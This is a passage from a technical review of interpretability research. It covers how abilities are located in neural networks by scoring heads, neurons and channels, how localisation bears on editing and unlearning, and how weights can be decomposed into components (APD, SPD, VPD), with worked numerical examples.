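Some good multi-task weights may also be impossible to reach by masking and scaling task vectors. Most merging methods use some held-out data to choose how strongly to add each task vector. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, used the same data to train the merged weights directly. This did better than the best scaling they could find for each of the four merging methods they tested, in both image and language models. In a smaller test with images, it still did better with one example per class.

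Direct training improved the accuracy of models merged for nine image tasks by 9 to 20 percentage points. The researchers split the change that training made to each model into a part that a weighted sum of the task vectors could produce and a remainder that it could not. Adding only the first part left accuracy almost unchanged. The improvement therefore depended on changes that could not be made by rescaling what each model had learned alone.

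## Locating abilities in large language models by neurons, channels and heads

Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights but only 1,024 attention heads. Masks over single weights take so much computation at this scale that researchers often score each neuron, channel or head instead, by how much it seems to matter for an ability, and treat the highest-scoring units as the ability's location. Most scoring methods only require running the model on suitable examples, without any training, and they produce a list short enough to inspect. As with masks over whole units, functions that share a unit are hard to tell apart.

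### Three ways to score a unit

The simplest method borrows the neuroscientists' comparison of target inputs, which require the ability, with closely matched control inputs, which do not. Researchers look for units that respond differently to the two sets. A common score is Welch's t-statistic:

t = (mean on targets − mean on controls) / √(s_T²/n_T + s_C²/n_C)

Here s_T and s_C are the standard deviations of the unit's activation in the two sets, and n_T and n_C are the numbers of examples. If a unit averages 1.2 on 100 targets and 0.8 on 100 controls, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both, t is 0.4/0.071, or about 5.7, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. But the unit may still have no effect on the model's answer. It may also be responding to some other difference between the sets, such as sentence length.

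Gradient attribution estimates how much each unit affects the answer. A single backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to every unit's activation, and multiplying the slope by the activation approximates the effect of setting that unit to zero. The approximation fails if the unit's effect levels off as its activation rises. For example, if an output equals a unit's activation up to 1 and then stays at 1, the slope at an activation of 2 is 0. The estimated effect is therefore 0, although setting the unit to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. To correct for this, some methods average the slope as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. Here the average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 gives the correct effect of 1. *SIMU* (2025), a study of removing knowledge from language models, describes a method of this kind for finding neurons that help a model remember particular data.

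Ablation measures each unit's effect directly, but testing units one at a time takes as many evaluations as there are units. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, instead remove many heads at once and then calculate which ones were responsible. Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from few measurements when most of the signal's entries are close to zero. Here the signal is a list x of the effects of removing each head. The method assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up.

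Suppose a model with seven heads gets 80% of sums right, and three runs with different groups of heads removed give these results:

| Run | Heads removed | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 40% | −40 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 80% | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 40% | −40 |

Head 5 alone could explain the results, since it is missing in runs 1 and 3 and present in run 2. So could heads 1 and 4 together, if each were worth 40 points. Ordinary regression can't choose between these explanations, because there are seven unknowns and three measurements. The researchers use the Lasso, a form of regression that also penalises the total size of the effects. It minimises

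(1/2M) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ × Σⱼ |xⱼ|

where M is the number of runs, yᵢ is the accuracy in run i, β₀ is the intact model's accuracy, and Φᵢⱼ is 1 if run i removes head j and 0 otherwise. Both explanations fit perfectly, but the first has a total effect of 40 and the second a total of 80, so the Lasso picks head 5. With λ = 1, it estimates the effect at −38.5 instead of −40, because the penalty pulls every estimate towards zero. This doesn't matter here, since the method only uses the ranking.

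The reduction in runs is greater for larger models, because the number needed grows roughly in proportion to k log(N/k), where N is the number of heads and k is the number that are important. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, 100 runs found five heads whose removal lowered accuracy by 48 percentage points. Selecting heads by testing all 1,024 separately gave the same drop. A greedy search, which removes the most important head and then tests all the others again, gave a drop of 55 points but took 5,120 runs.

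The assumption that effects add up fails for OR gates, where either of two heads is enough to perform the function. Suppose accuracy falls by 40 points only if heads 6 and 7 are both missing. With the three groups above, accuracy would fall in runs 1 and 2, and the Lasso would attribute the whole drop to head 6. Removing groups can therefore reveal a function that single removals miss, but it may identify only one of the heads that perform it.

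### Heads for mathematics, code and swearing

Bair and colleagues searched three Llama and three Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, for heads involved in mathematics, writing code, swearing and rhyming. For each ability, they set the top five heads to zero. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 23 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model, while the average on four general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points. For code, accuracy fell by 7 to 49 points on the target test and by at most 3.7 points on the general benchmarks.

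The mathematics heads found with one dataset also mattered on another. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the heads found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on simple arithmetic by 60 points. Removing two heads alone lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues had identified both in an earlier study of arithmetic, where one tended to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

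The drop in arithmetic accuracy can't be due only to these heads being needed for writing long solutions, because the arithmetic test, like the general benchmarks, has the model choose among given answers. That explanation is harder to exclude for code, since both code tests require the model to write programs, while the general benchmarks don't require long answers. The main controls are the general benchmarks and the slower searches. Removing five random heads would more directly test how easily accuracy on the arithmetic and code tests falls.

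The selected heads are necessary but not sufficient. The models did badly when the researchers kept these heads and removed most of the others. The list also depends on the search. The method found on average a third of the five heads that ranked highest in one-at-a-time testing with 100 runs, and about half with 300. Bair and colleagues attribute the misses mostly to the lower-ranked heads having little effect, but the method found only half of the top two with 100 runs and two-thirds with 300.

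Some heads, which the researchers call universal heads, mattered for many tasks. The researchers exclude them from the lists for particular abilities. Removing one such head from the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks. Without this head, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and on one code test it answered every question with the same function for checking prime numbers.

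The results only partly support Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models localise abilities more strongly. Removing five mathematics heads lowered accuracy by 23 points in the smallest Llama model and by 41 in the two larger ones. In the Qwen family, however, the model with 7 billion weights lost 61 points and the one with 14 billion lost only 23, while the smallest model lost the most on code. These drops also depend on each model's initial accuracy.

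Better evidence shows that what heads do can vary with model size. Each of the two smaller Llama models relied on the same one or two heads to answer tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing one of these heads reduced accuracy to near chance on those tests and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but left accuracy on other general benchmarks intact. The head therefore seems to serve a type of question rather than a subject. No such head was found in the 8-billion-weight model.

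### Channels that differ between two models

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, compare two models on the same inputs, rather than one model on two kinds of input. Their main pair is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, and a version specialised in mathematics, both built on the same pretrained model. A channel is one number in the output of a weight matrix, produced by one row of weights. Each channel's score is the average absolute difference between its activations in the two models. For mathematics and science in each of 11 languages, they select the highest-scoring 1% of channels, or 17,505.

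They describe the channels for different abilities as naturally disentangled, but the channels separate mainly by language. The channels for English and Arabic mathematics overlap by 25%, whereas those for mathematics and science overlap by 68% in English and 81% in Arabic. In models based on LLaMA-2, the channels for English mathematics, science and code overlap by more than 80%. One possible reason is that the score doesn't account for a channel's usual range, so a channel with large activations may rank highly whatever the subject.

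The selected channels are also mostly not the ones whose weights differ most between the two models. For English and Arabic, the two top-1% lists shared only 4% to 6% of their channels, compared with 1% expected by chance. In some other languages the overlap reached 20% to 25%. Some mismatch is expected. A small weight change in an early layer can shift many later activations, so a channel's activations can shift even if training barely changed its weights. A large weight change may also have little effect on a given kind of input.

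To test whether the channels are useful, Jin and colleagues tried to restore the mathematics model's ability in science in nine languages. They moved the weights of the selected channels part of the way towards the general model's values. They compared this with several merging methods, including DARE, which keeps a random share of the weight differences and enlarges them to compensate for the rest.

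| Model | Mathematics (English and Chinese) | Science (nine other languages) |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 78.0% | 25.5% |
| Mathematics model | 88.2% | 12.3% |
| With DARE | 88.6% | 13.2% |
| With selected channels | 87.4% | 16.0% |
| With fine-tuning only | 81.2% | 16.7% |
| With selected channels, then fine-tuning | 85.0% | 19.2% |

Selecting channels by their activations worked better than selecting them at random and made later fine-tuning more effective. But the science test, GPQA, offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score 25%. The general model did no better than guessing, and every version of the mathematics model did worse. A model that scores 12% must often fail to give a usable answer, so the transfer may have restored the ability to answer in the expected form rather than any knowledge of science.

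A second experiment merged three LLaMA-2 models specialised in mathematics, science and code. The average score was 41.8, compared with 41.6 for plain task arithmetic. The masks kept the top 90% of channels, so the experiment barely tests localisation.

### Units for reasoning about other minds

*On Emergent Social World Models* tests whether language models use the same units for theory of mind (working out what others believe or want) and pragmatics (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words). Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. Better models tend to do better at both, which could explain the correlation, so the paper also examines the units of 20 models.

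In one target story, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out, and the model has to predict where he will look first. In a matching control story, a printed bus schedule has gone out of date, and the model has to give the time printed on it. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first involves a belief. The researchers selected up to 1% of a model's units by their t-statistics and set them to zero. For comparison, they also zeroed the same number of "least active" units, those with the smallest difference between the two kinds of story.

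Five of the six predictions held when results were averaged over models and ways of selecting units. Removing the selected units lowered accuracy on theory of mind and on pragmatics, lowered each more than removing the control units did, and caused no clear drop on general language tests. The data did not clearly support the sixth prediction, that removing the selected units would lower accuracy more on pragmatics than on general language.

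The advantage over the control was also small. On the scale of the statistical model, removing the selected units lowered performance by 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics compared with the intact models, but by only 0.06 and 0.07 compared with the control. This suggests that removing the control units did most of the same damage. Only selections based on stories about beliefs and economic games clearly beat the control. The selection based on speakers' intentions did not, although it seems the most relevant to pragmatics.

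Removing the selected units also impaired entity tracking, which requires a model to follow objects as their location or state changes. Understanding the story about Tom's keys requires this too, so some of the shared units may track objects rather than mental states.

### Heads chosen for being separate

Li and Li (2026), in *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, looked for heads that serve a single skill. They examined four skills (counting, judging position, comparing sizes and comparing distances) in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, which process images as well as text. (They are not the Li and Li who studied neuron overlap in early pretraining.)

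To score a head, they run the model on a picture and an edited picture with a different answer. They copy the head's output from the second run into the first and measure how far the model's preference moves towards the edited picture's answer. They repeat this with several answer formats and visual styles, because a head that only helps to output the letter "A" could otherwise look like a counting head.

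Li and Li count a head as specific to a skill if its score for that skill passes a minimum and is at least λ times its highest score for any other skill. They choose λ separately for each skill to maximise separability. Separability is how much intervening on the selected heads affects the target skill, minus the largest effect on any other skill. They first subtract the effect of intervening on random heads, matched in number and range of layers. On new examples, average separability was 28.4 points in Qwen2.5-VL, 32.6 in Qwen3-VL and 20.0 in Gemma-4.

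These scores show that separable heads exist, but not that the skills as a whole are separate, because the selection rule discards shared heads. Suppose counting depends on 20 heads, and 15 of them also help with judging position. The rule could select the other five and find excellent separation, although most of the machinery is shared. As with the masks that Lepori and colleagues chose, testing on new examples does not remove this bias. The researchers' own comparison in Qwen2.5-VL shows how much the rule matters:

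| Heads selected for each skill | Average separability |
|---|---|
| The 20 with the highest scores | −4.7 |
| The same, without heads selected for several skills | 8.4 |
| One value of λ for all skills | 23.5 |
| The best value of λ for each skill | 28.4 |

On average, intervening on a skill's 20 highest-scoring heads harmed some other skill more than the target. The measure is strict because it subtracts the effect on whichever of the other three skills suffers most, so heads that mattered equally to all four could easily score slightly below zero. Still, there is no sign that the skills' most important heads are separate before the rule removes the shared ones. Bair and colleagues' results call for similar caution because they excluded universal heads, though their search did not directly reward separation. Such studies would be more useful if they also reported how much of each skill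 depends on the shared heads.

Li and Li also measured composability, using questions that need two skills, such as how many apples are to the left of a box. They disrupted the heads for both skills and compared the damage with that from disrupting one skill's heads plus an equal number of random heads. The additional damage averaged 6.3, 8.1 and 3.3 points in the three models, although it was negative for some pairs of skills. Positive values suggest that the two sets of heads have different functions, but they don't show that one set uses the other's output.

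The four studies also mean different things by a skill or ability:

| Study | What counts as a skill | How it selects units |
|---|---|---|
| Bair and colleagues | good performance on a benchmark that needs more than recalling facts | removing them lowers the score |
| Jin and colleagues | competence in one subject and one language | their activations differ between two models |
| *On Emergent Social World Models* | whatever the target stories require and the controls do not | they respond differently to the two |
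| Li and Li | a capability with a single purpose that can combine with others | they affect one skill much more than the rest |

Solving GSM8K problems counts as one skill by the first definition but several by the last, since it involves understanding a story, planning and calculating. The two most important heads that Bair and colleagues found seem to read the numbers in a sum, which is a narrower skill still. Studies that define a skill differently can therefore reach different conclusions about whether mathematics is localised without contradicting each other.

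### From locating an ability to changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the place where a model stores a fact is also the best place to change it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers bring the answer back. They also used the editing method ROME to change each fact at nine layers, for example to make the model say that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

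The location that tracing found for a fact was a poor guide to where editing it would work best. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's success rate was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, and when they tried to erase or strengthen facts instead of replacing them. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others, so tracing could correctly show where a model carries a fact and still be a poor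 guide to where to edit it.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that locating mechanisms can improve both editing and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model). Later experiments tested this by training models to store knowledge in a known place.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) first compared three localisation methods with random selection, using facts about fictitious authors in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Each method chose a tenth of the value vectors, which are the outgoing weights of feedforward neurons, and unlearning could change only those. Random selection balanced forgetting the target facts and retaining the rest better than any of the three methods.

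The methods might have chosen the wrong place, so the researchers trained new models in which learning the target facts could change only a known tenth of the value vectors. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either that tenth or a different tenth chosen at random. Across both models and four unlearning methods, changing the true location gave no significant advantage, with every p-value above 0.3.

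Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *LACUNA*. They stored personal details of invented people in known individual weights of models with 1 and 7 billion weights, putting the details to be forgotten in different weights from those to be retained. Existing unlearning methods hardly targeted the right weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise method ranked a weight that held the target details above one that did not about 51.5% of the time, where chance is 50%.

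The researchers also tested an "oracle" method that was given the right weights and changed almost nothing else. It suppressed email addresses about as well as the best existing method, and fewer addresses came back after the model was trained further on other people's details. But for phone and driver's licence numbers, the best existing method was as resistant to this further training as the oracle.

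The two studies may disagree because they ran different tests. Lee and colleagues measured what the models still produced after unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge. Changing the wrong weights may hide a fact without erasing it, and only a recovery test would detect this. But Boglioni and colleagues also stored the retained details in different weights, which made the correct location unusually useful, and they acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so locally. Their oracle also used a different training objective from the methods it was compared with. Applying that objective to an equal number of random weights would show how much the location contributed.

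The location of an ability may also move during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on general questions. Training only the 800 components in the arithmetic circuit worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components. When they trained all the weights, the circuit changed considerably, especially in the attention heads.

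Feedforward components moved less, which may explain why localisation seems more useful for factual knowledge. When the researchers tried to remove knowledge of biology, the model's error rate on the target questions was 73.6% with the located components and 71.6% with random ones. For a copying skill that depends mainly on attention, the rates were almost equal, at 95.5% and 95.2%.

Chen and colleagues then returned to the original model and trained only components chosen from the circuit that existed after an ordinary fine-tuning run. This substantially improved the model's arithmetic. The method isn't practical, because it requires fine-tuning the model first, but the result suggests that the choice of components matters when it matches where the ability will end up.

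Grafting and channel transfer avoid this problem because they start with a second model that already has the ability, so neither has to predict where training will put it. They can therefore succeed even when localised training fails. Removing two heads can ruin a model's arithmetic even if training those two heads is a poor way to improve it. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats choosing which weights to update as a separate problem from locating knowledge, and considers the location as evidence when making that choice.

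## Finding parts without naming the function first

Mask searches can only find functions that someone has thought to look for. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since they had to decide in advance that "inside" and "contact" were the subroutines. If a network solved the same puzzle by counting separate outlines, for example, neither search would reveal it. Lepori and colleagues suggest unsupervised methods, which divide the network first; people then work out what each part does. Researchers have tried this by sorting neurons into groups and by splitting the weights into a sum of components.

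### Sorting neurons into groups

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and a line joins two neurons in neighbouring layers. The strength of the line is the absolute value of the weight between them. The aim is to cut the graph into k groups so that most of the strong lines stay inside a group. The score for a cut is the n-cut, which adds up one fraction for each group:

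n-cut = sum over groups of (strength of lines leaving the group) / (strength of lines at all its neurons)

The denominator counts a line twice if both its ends are in the group. If a group's internal lines have a total strength of 9 and its lines to other groups total 2, its fraction is 2 / (2 × 9 + 2) = 0.1. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of connection strength that leaves a group.

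Finding the best cut of a large graph would take far too long, so spectral clustering finds a good one instead. It gives each neuron k coordinates, taken from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the connection strengths. Strongly connected neurons tend to get similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm then groups the neurons whose coordinates are close.

The researchers trained feedforward networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST, a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They pruned 90% of the weights and cut each network into four groups. They then shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and cut the shuffled networks too.

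| Training data | Dropout | Networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffles | Average n-cut | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

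Training therefore often produces groups, but they are weak. Even at the lowest average, 1.73, 43% of a group's connection strength leads out of it, compared with 50% in the shuffled networks. The researchers call the networks "still rather monolithic".

They also trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks that memorised these labels had an average n-cut of 1.88, the same as for the networks trained on clothes without dropout. Random labels contain no subtasks to divide between modules, so a low n-cut can't by itself show that the groups have meaningful functions. A follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), used twelve groups and extended the method to convolutional networks, but it still measured only how the neurons were connected.

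Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested what the groups do. They clustered the neurons of image classifiers either by their weights or by their activity. In the second case, two neurons are strongly linked if their activations rise and fall together (or in opposition) across images. They split each group by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group is important if removing it lowers the network's performance, and coherent if its neurons tend to respond to the same feature of the input.

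More of the groups were unusually important than chance would predict, but the groups were not always more important than random ones on average. This can happen if a few groups matter a lot and many others matter less than random ones. The groups were reliably more coherent than random ones, except when the feature was the class of the image. Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, found weights whose removal mainly reduced performance on one class. The two studies used different networks and measures, but both results would be expected if the weights for one class run through neurons that many classes share.

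We also can't infer what a group does from its importance. To show that two groups have distinct functions, a researcher would need a double dissociation, which requires naming some candidate abilities after all.

Csordás and colleagues doubt that groups found in this way correspond to functions. Béna and Goodman's modules were much more separate than these groups, and even they specialised only weakly. Clustering also puts each neuron in exactly one group, so it can't describe two functions that use the same neurons.

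### Splitting the weights into a sum

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) allow parts to overlap completely. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the network's weights θ as a sum of components, P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C. Every component has its own value for every weight, so one weight can belong partly to several components.

Take a layer with two inputs, x and y, and two outputs. Suppose that x and y are always either equal or exactly opposite. The layer is the sum of two components:

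| | Whole layer | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 3x + y | 2x + 2y | x − y |
| Second output | 4x − 2y | x + y | 3x − 3y |
| Outputs for x = 1, y = 1 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Outputs for x = 1, y = −1 | 2 and 6 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 6 |

Component A produces the whole output when the inputs are equal, and component B produces it when they are opposite. A binary mask could not separate them, because deleting any of the layer's four weights changes the output for both kinds of input. Both functions' masks would therefore keep all four weights. Their IoU would be 1, and a researcher would conclude that the layer has no separate parts.

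But there are infinitely many ways to write a layer as a sum. APD chooses between them by training the components with three losses:

- Faithfulness is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- Minimality starts by using gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output for a given input. It then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components and measures how far the output differs from the original.
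- Simplicity is the sum of |λ|^p over the singular values λ of the active components' matrices, with p between 0 and 1. The number of non-zero singular values is the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent input directions it responds to.

In the example, keeping the layer whole is faithful and needs only one component, but that component has rank 2. A and B each have rank 1, because A responds only to x + y and B only to x − y. Splitting the layer into its four individual weights also gives components of rank 1, but every input would need all four. With k = 1, only the split into A and B does well on all three losses.

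Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them, which works because few inputs are active at once. Its weight matrix has one column for each input, and a column matters only when its input is active, so the correct decomposition has five components. APD found all five, while singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could find at most two.

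Another network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so most neurons contributed to several functions. APD found a component for each function, although some components also partly represented a second function.

However, APD worked only within a narrow range of settings. It requires choosing k, the number of components each input may use, and nobody knows the right value in advance for a realistic network. Each component is also as large as the whole network, so even a few thousand would be impractical for a language model.

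### Ablating by random amounts

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address both problems with a method called SPD. They split each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces. Each piece reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so for a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a piece takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

SPD also replaces k with a causal importance, g, for every piece on every input. Small networks learn to predict g, which lies between 0 and 1. During training, the program multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 therefore stays intact, while one with g = 0 may stay, disappear or shrink by any amount. The total loss is

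L = L_faithful + β₁ × L_random + β₂ × L_layer + β₃ × (sum of g^p)

L_random measures how much the random ablations change the output. L_layer does the same while ablating pieces in one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term pushes every importance g towards 0, so a piece keeps a high g only if ablating it changes the output. When x and y both equal 1 in the two-component example, A must have g = 1 and B can have g = 0, because the outputs stay at 4 and 2 however much of B remains.

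Removing random amounts of the unimportant pieces is a stricter test than deleting them all together. Two pieces might cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one ruins the output. SPD then has to count both as important. It can still miss a backup, though, because when two paths form an OR gate, marking either one as important and the other as removable satisfies the loss.

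The table compares the components with the columns of the known weight matrix. A perfect decomposition would score 1 for both direction (cosine similarity) and size (the component's length divided by the column's).

| Toy network | APD: direction | APD: size | SPD: direction | SPD: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs through 2 numbers | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs through 10 numbers | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
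| 5 through 2, with an extra copying layer | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 through 10, with an extra copying layer | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The two methods disagreed on the network with 100 functions. Both split the matrix leading into its neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. But APD split the matrix leading out of them into about 100 parts, while SPD treated it as one component of rank 50. The SPD researchers did not know beforehand which answer was right. They favour their own because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly and better fits their theory, and they attribute APD's answer to a poor choice of k. They are probably right, but a toy model is a weak test when the results of the methods being tested help determine the correct answer.

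SPD is sensitive to its settings too. When β₃ was too high, it also split the outgoing matrix into roughly one piece per function. The 2026 post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* traces this to a mathematical bug that allowed negative importances. In networks with two or three layers, SPD's results varied with the random starting point.

### From toy networks to language models

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers by letting a piece's importance at one token depend on the other tokens. They first decomposed a two-layer model that is given a list of tokens containing a marker twice and must output the token that followed the first marker. The model has to do this in two steps. It first records, at the token after the first marker, that this token follows the marker, and then uses that record to find the token from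 the position of the second marker.

The decomposition recovered both steps. It used one piece in each of five of the model's six decomposed matrices, and eleven in the sixth, which carries the token's identity. The final outputs almost matched the original model's, but the attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably, so matching outputs did not guarantee that the intermediate steps matched.

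They then decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf, and got 96 active pieces. Suppressing two of these, which were active on Bryant's name, made "basketball" much less likely and hardly affected the golf sentence. Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the model stores the fact, but Bayazit and colleagues' results show that weights can be critical for expressing a fact without storing it.

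Using so little data also brings back the risk that the search creates a function. Most pieces play no role in processing two sentences, so training can write a new computation into them. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only a random selection of layers at a time, so the pieces had to work with the original layers around them.

The main successor in 2026 is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used it to decompose the 28 million weights outside the word embeddings of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights in total. This appears to be the largest model that anyone has decomposed in every layer over a broad range of text, since the work on GPT-2 small, which is larger, covered only two sentences.

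VPD adds two losses to SPD. For the first, an adversary uses gradients to find how much of each supposedly unimportant piece to include to change the output most, and training penalises that change. The second penalises pieces that are important for many tokens, because a single rank-1 piece can combine two unrelated mechanisms. The penalty for a piece that is fully important for n tokens is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). This expression is 9,967 for one piece fully important for 1,000 tokens, but totals 8,969 for two pieces fully important for 500 tokens each, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty.

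The model had 9,972 active pieces, and an average token used 205 of them, or about 2%. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders, which replace parts of a model with wide networks that are easier to interpret, used more pieces whenever more were available. VPD's stable count is good evidence that the number of pieces reflects something about the model, and not just how many the researchers allowed. Repeating the decomposition on an untrained model would show how much of the structure comes from training.

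### What the pieces do

A search over whole attention heads could easily miss the roles of some pieces. In the second layer, one piece of the matrix for queries (what a token looks for) and one piece of the matrix for keys (what it offers to other tokens) together make tokens attend to recent ones in several heads at once. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece had little effect.

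Working out what each piece does still requires interpretation. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label the pieces, but its labels did not reflect that two of them mainly respond to a token's position near the start of a text. In another test, a language model had to pick out the one example that did not activate a piece. It did about as well as with standard transcoders, once the researchers had filtered out very low importances.

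To test whether the pieces are useful for editing, the researchers changed one piece's output so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but a small LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. An adapter trained on ten examples caused more side effects than the manual edit in text generally, though fewer near the emoticons. The researchers say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces specifically for emoticons, so it is a favourable case.

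### Are they the right pieces?

The decomposition loses a substantial part of what the model learned. The table shows the model's loss on new text and how much of its original pretraining would be needed to reach that loss.

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
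| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Adversarial ablation reveals a more serious problem. After 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so the outputs had almost nothing to do with the original's. Some supposedly unimportant pieces are therefore very important in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness but don't know how much to require. They argue that perfect robustness would be too strict, since an adversary can exploit tiny interactions that would never matter in practice.

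The experiments with the adversary are also relevant to ordinary mask searches. Given the text "< u , v", the model assigns a 54.7% probability to the closing bracket ">". A search that only removed unneeded pieces found a circuit of 14 pieces that predicted the bracket correctly. The circuit failed completely once the adversary could bring back parts of the removed pieces, so it worked only while the rest of the model was switched off.

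A search with the adversary found a larger circuit that included pieces carrying the second layer's attention output. Removing these pieces from the full model lowered the probability of ">" to 1.5%. But removing them from the circuit, with everything outside it switched off, left the prediction near 100%. A test of sufficiency alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model does not need them.

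The researchers say in their post that this casts doubt on the subnetworks that most other methods find. The warning is fair for any study that tests only whether a subnetwork works by itself, but they examined only a few prompts in one small model. The larger circuit may also include pieces that matter only under the adversary's unusual ablations.

Such methods also have difficulty separating functions that are always active together, because they tell functions apart by when the network uses them. In the two-component example, if y were always 0, every input would need both A and B, and nothing in the data would favour that split over many others. One of the researchers acknowledges in the comments below the post that VPD would have trouble if a layer had many circuits that were all active on every token. The query and key pieces for attending to recent tokens are each active on over 96%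 of tokens, so functions that are almost always active do occur in real models.
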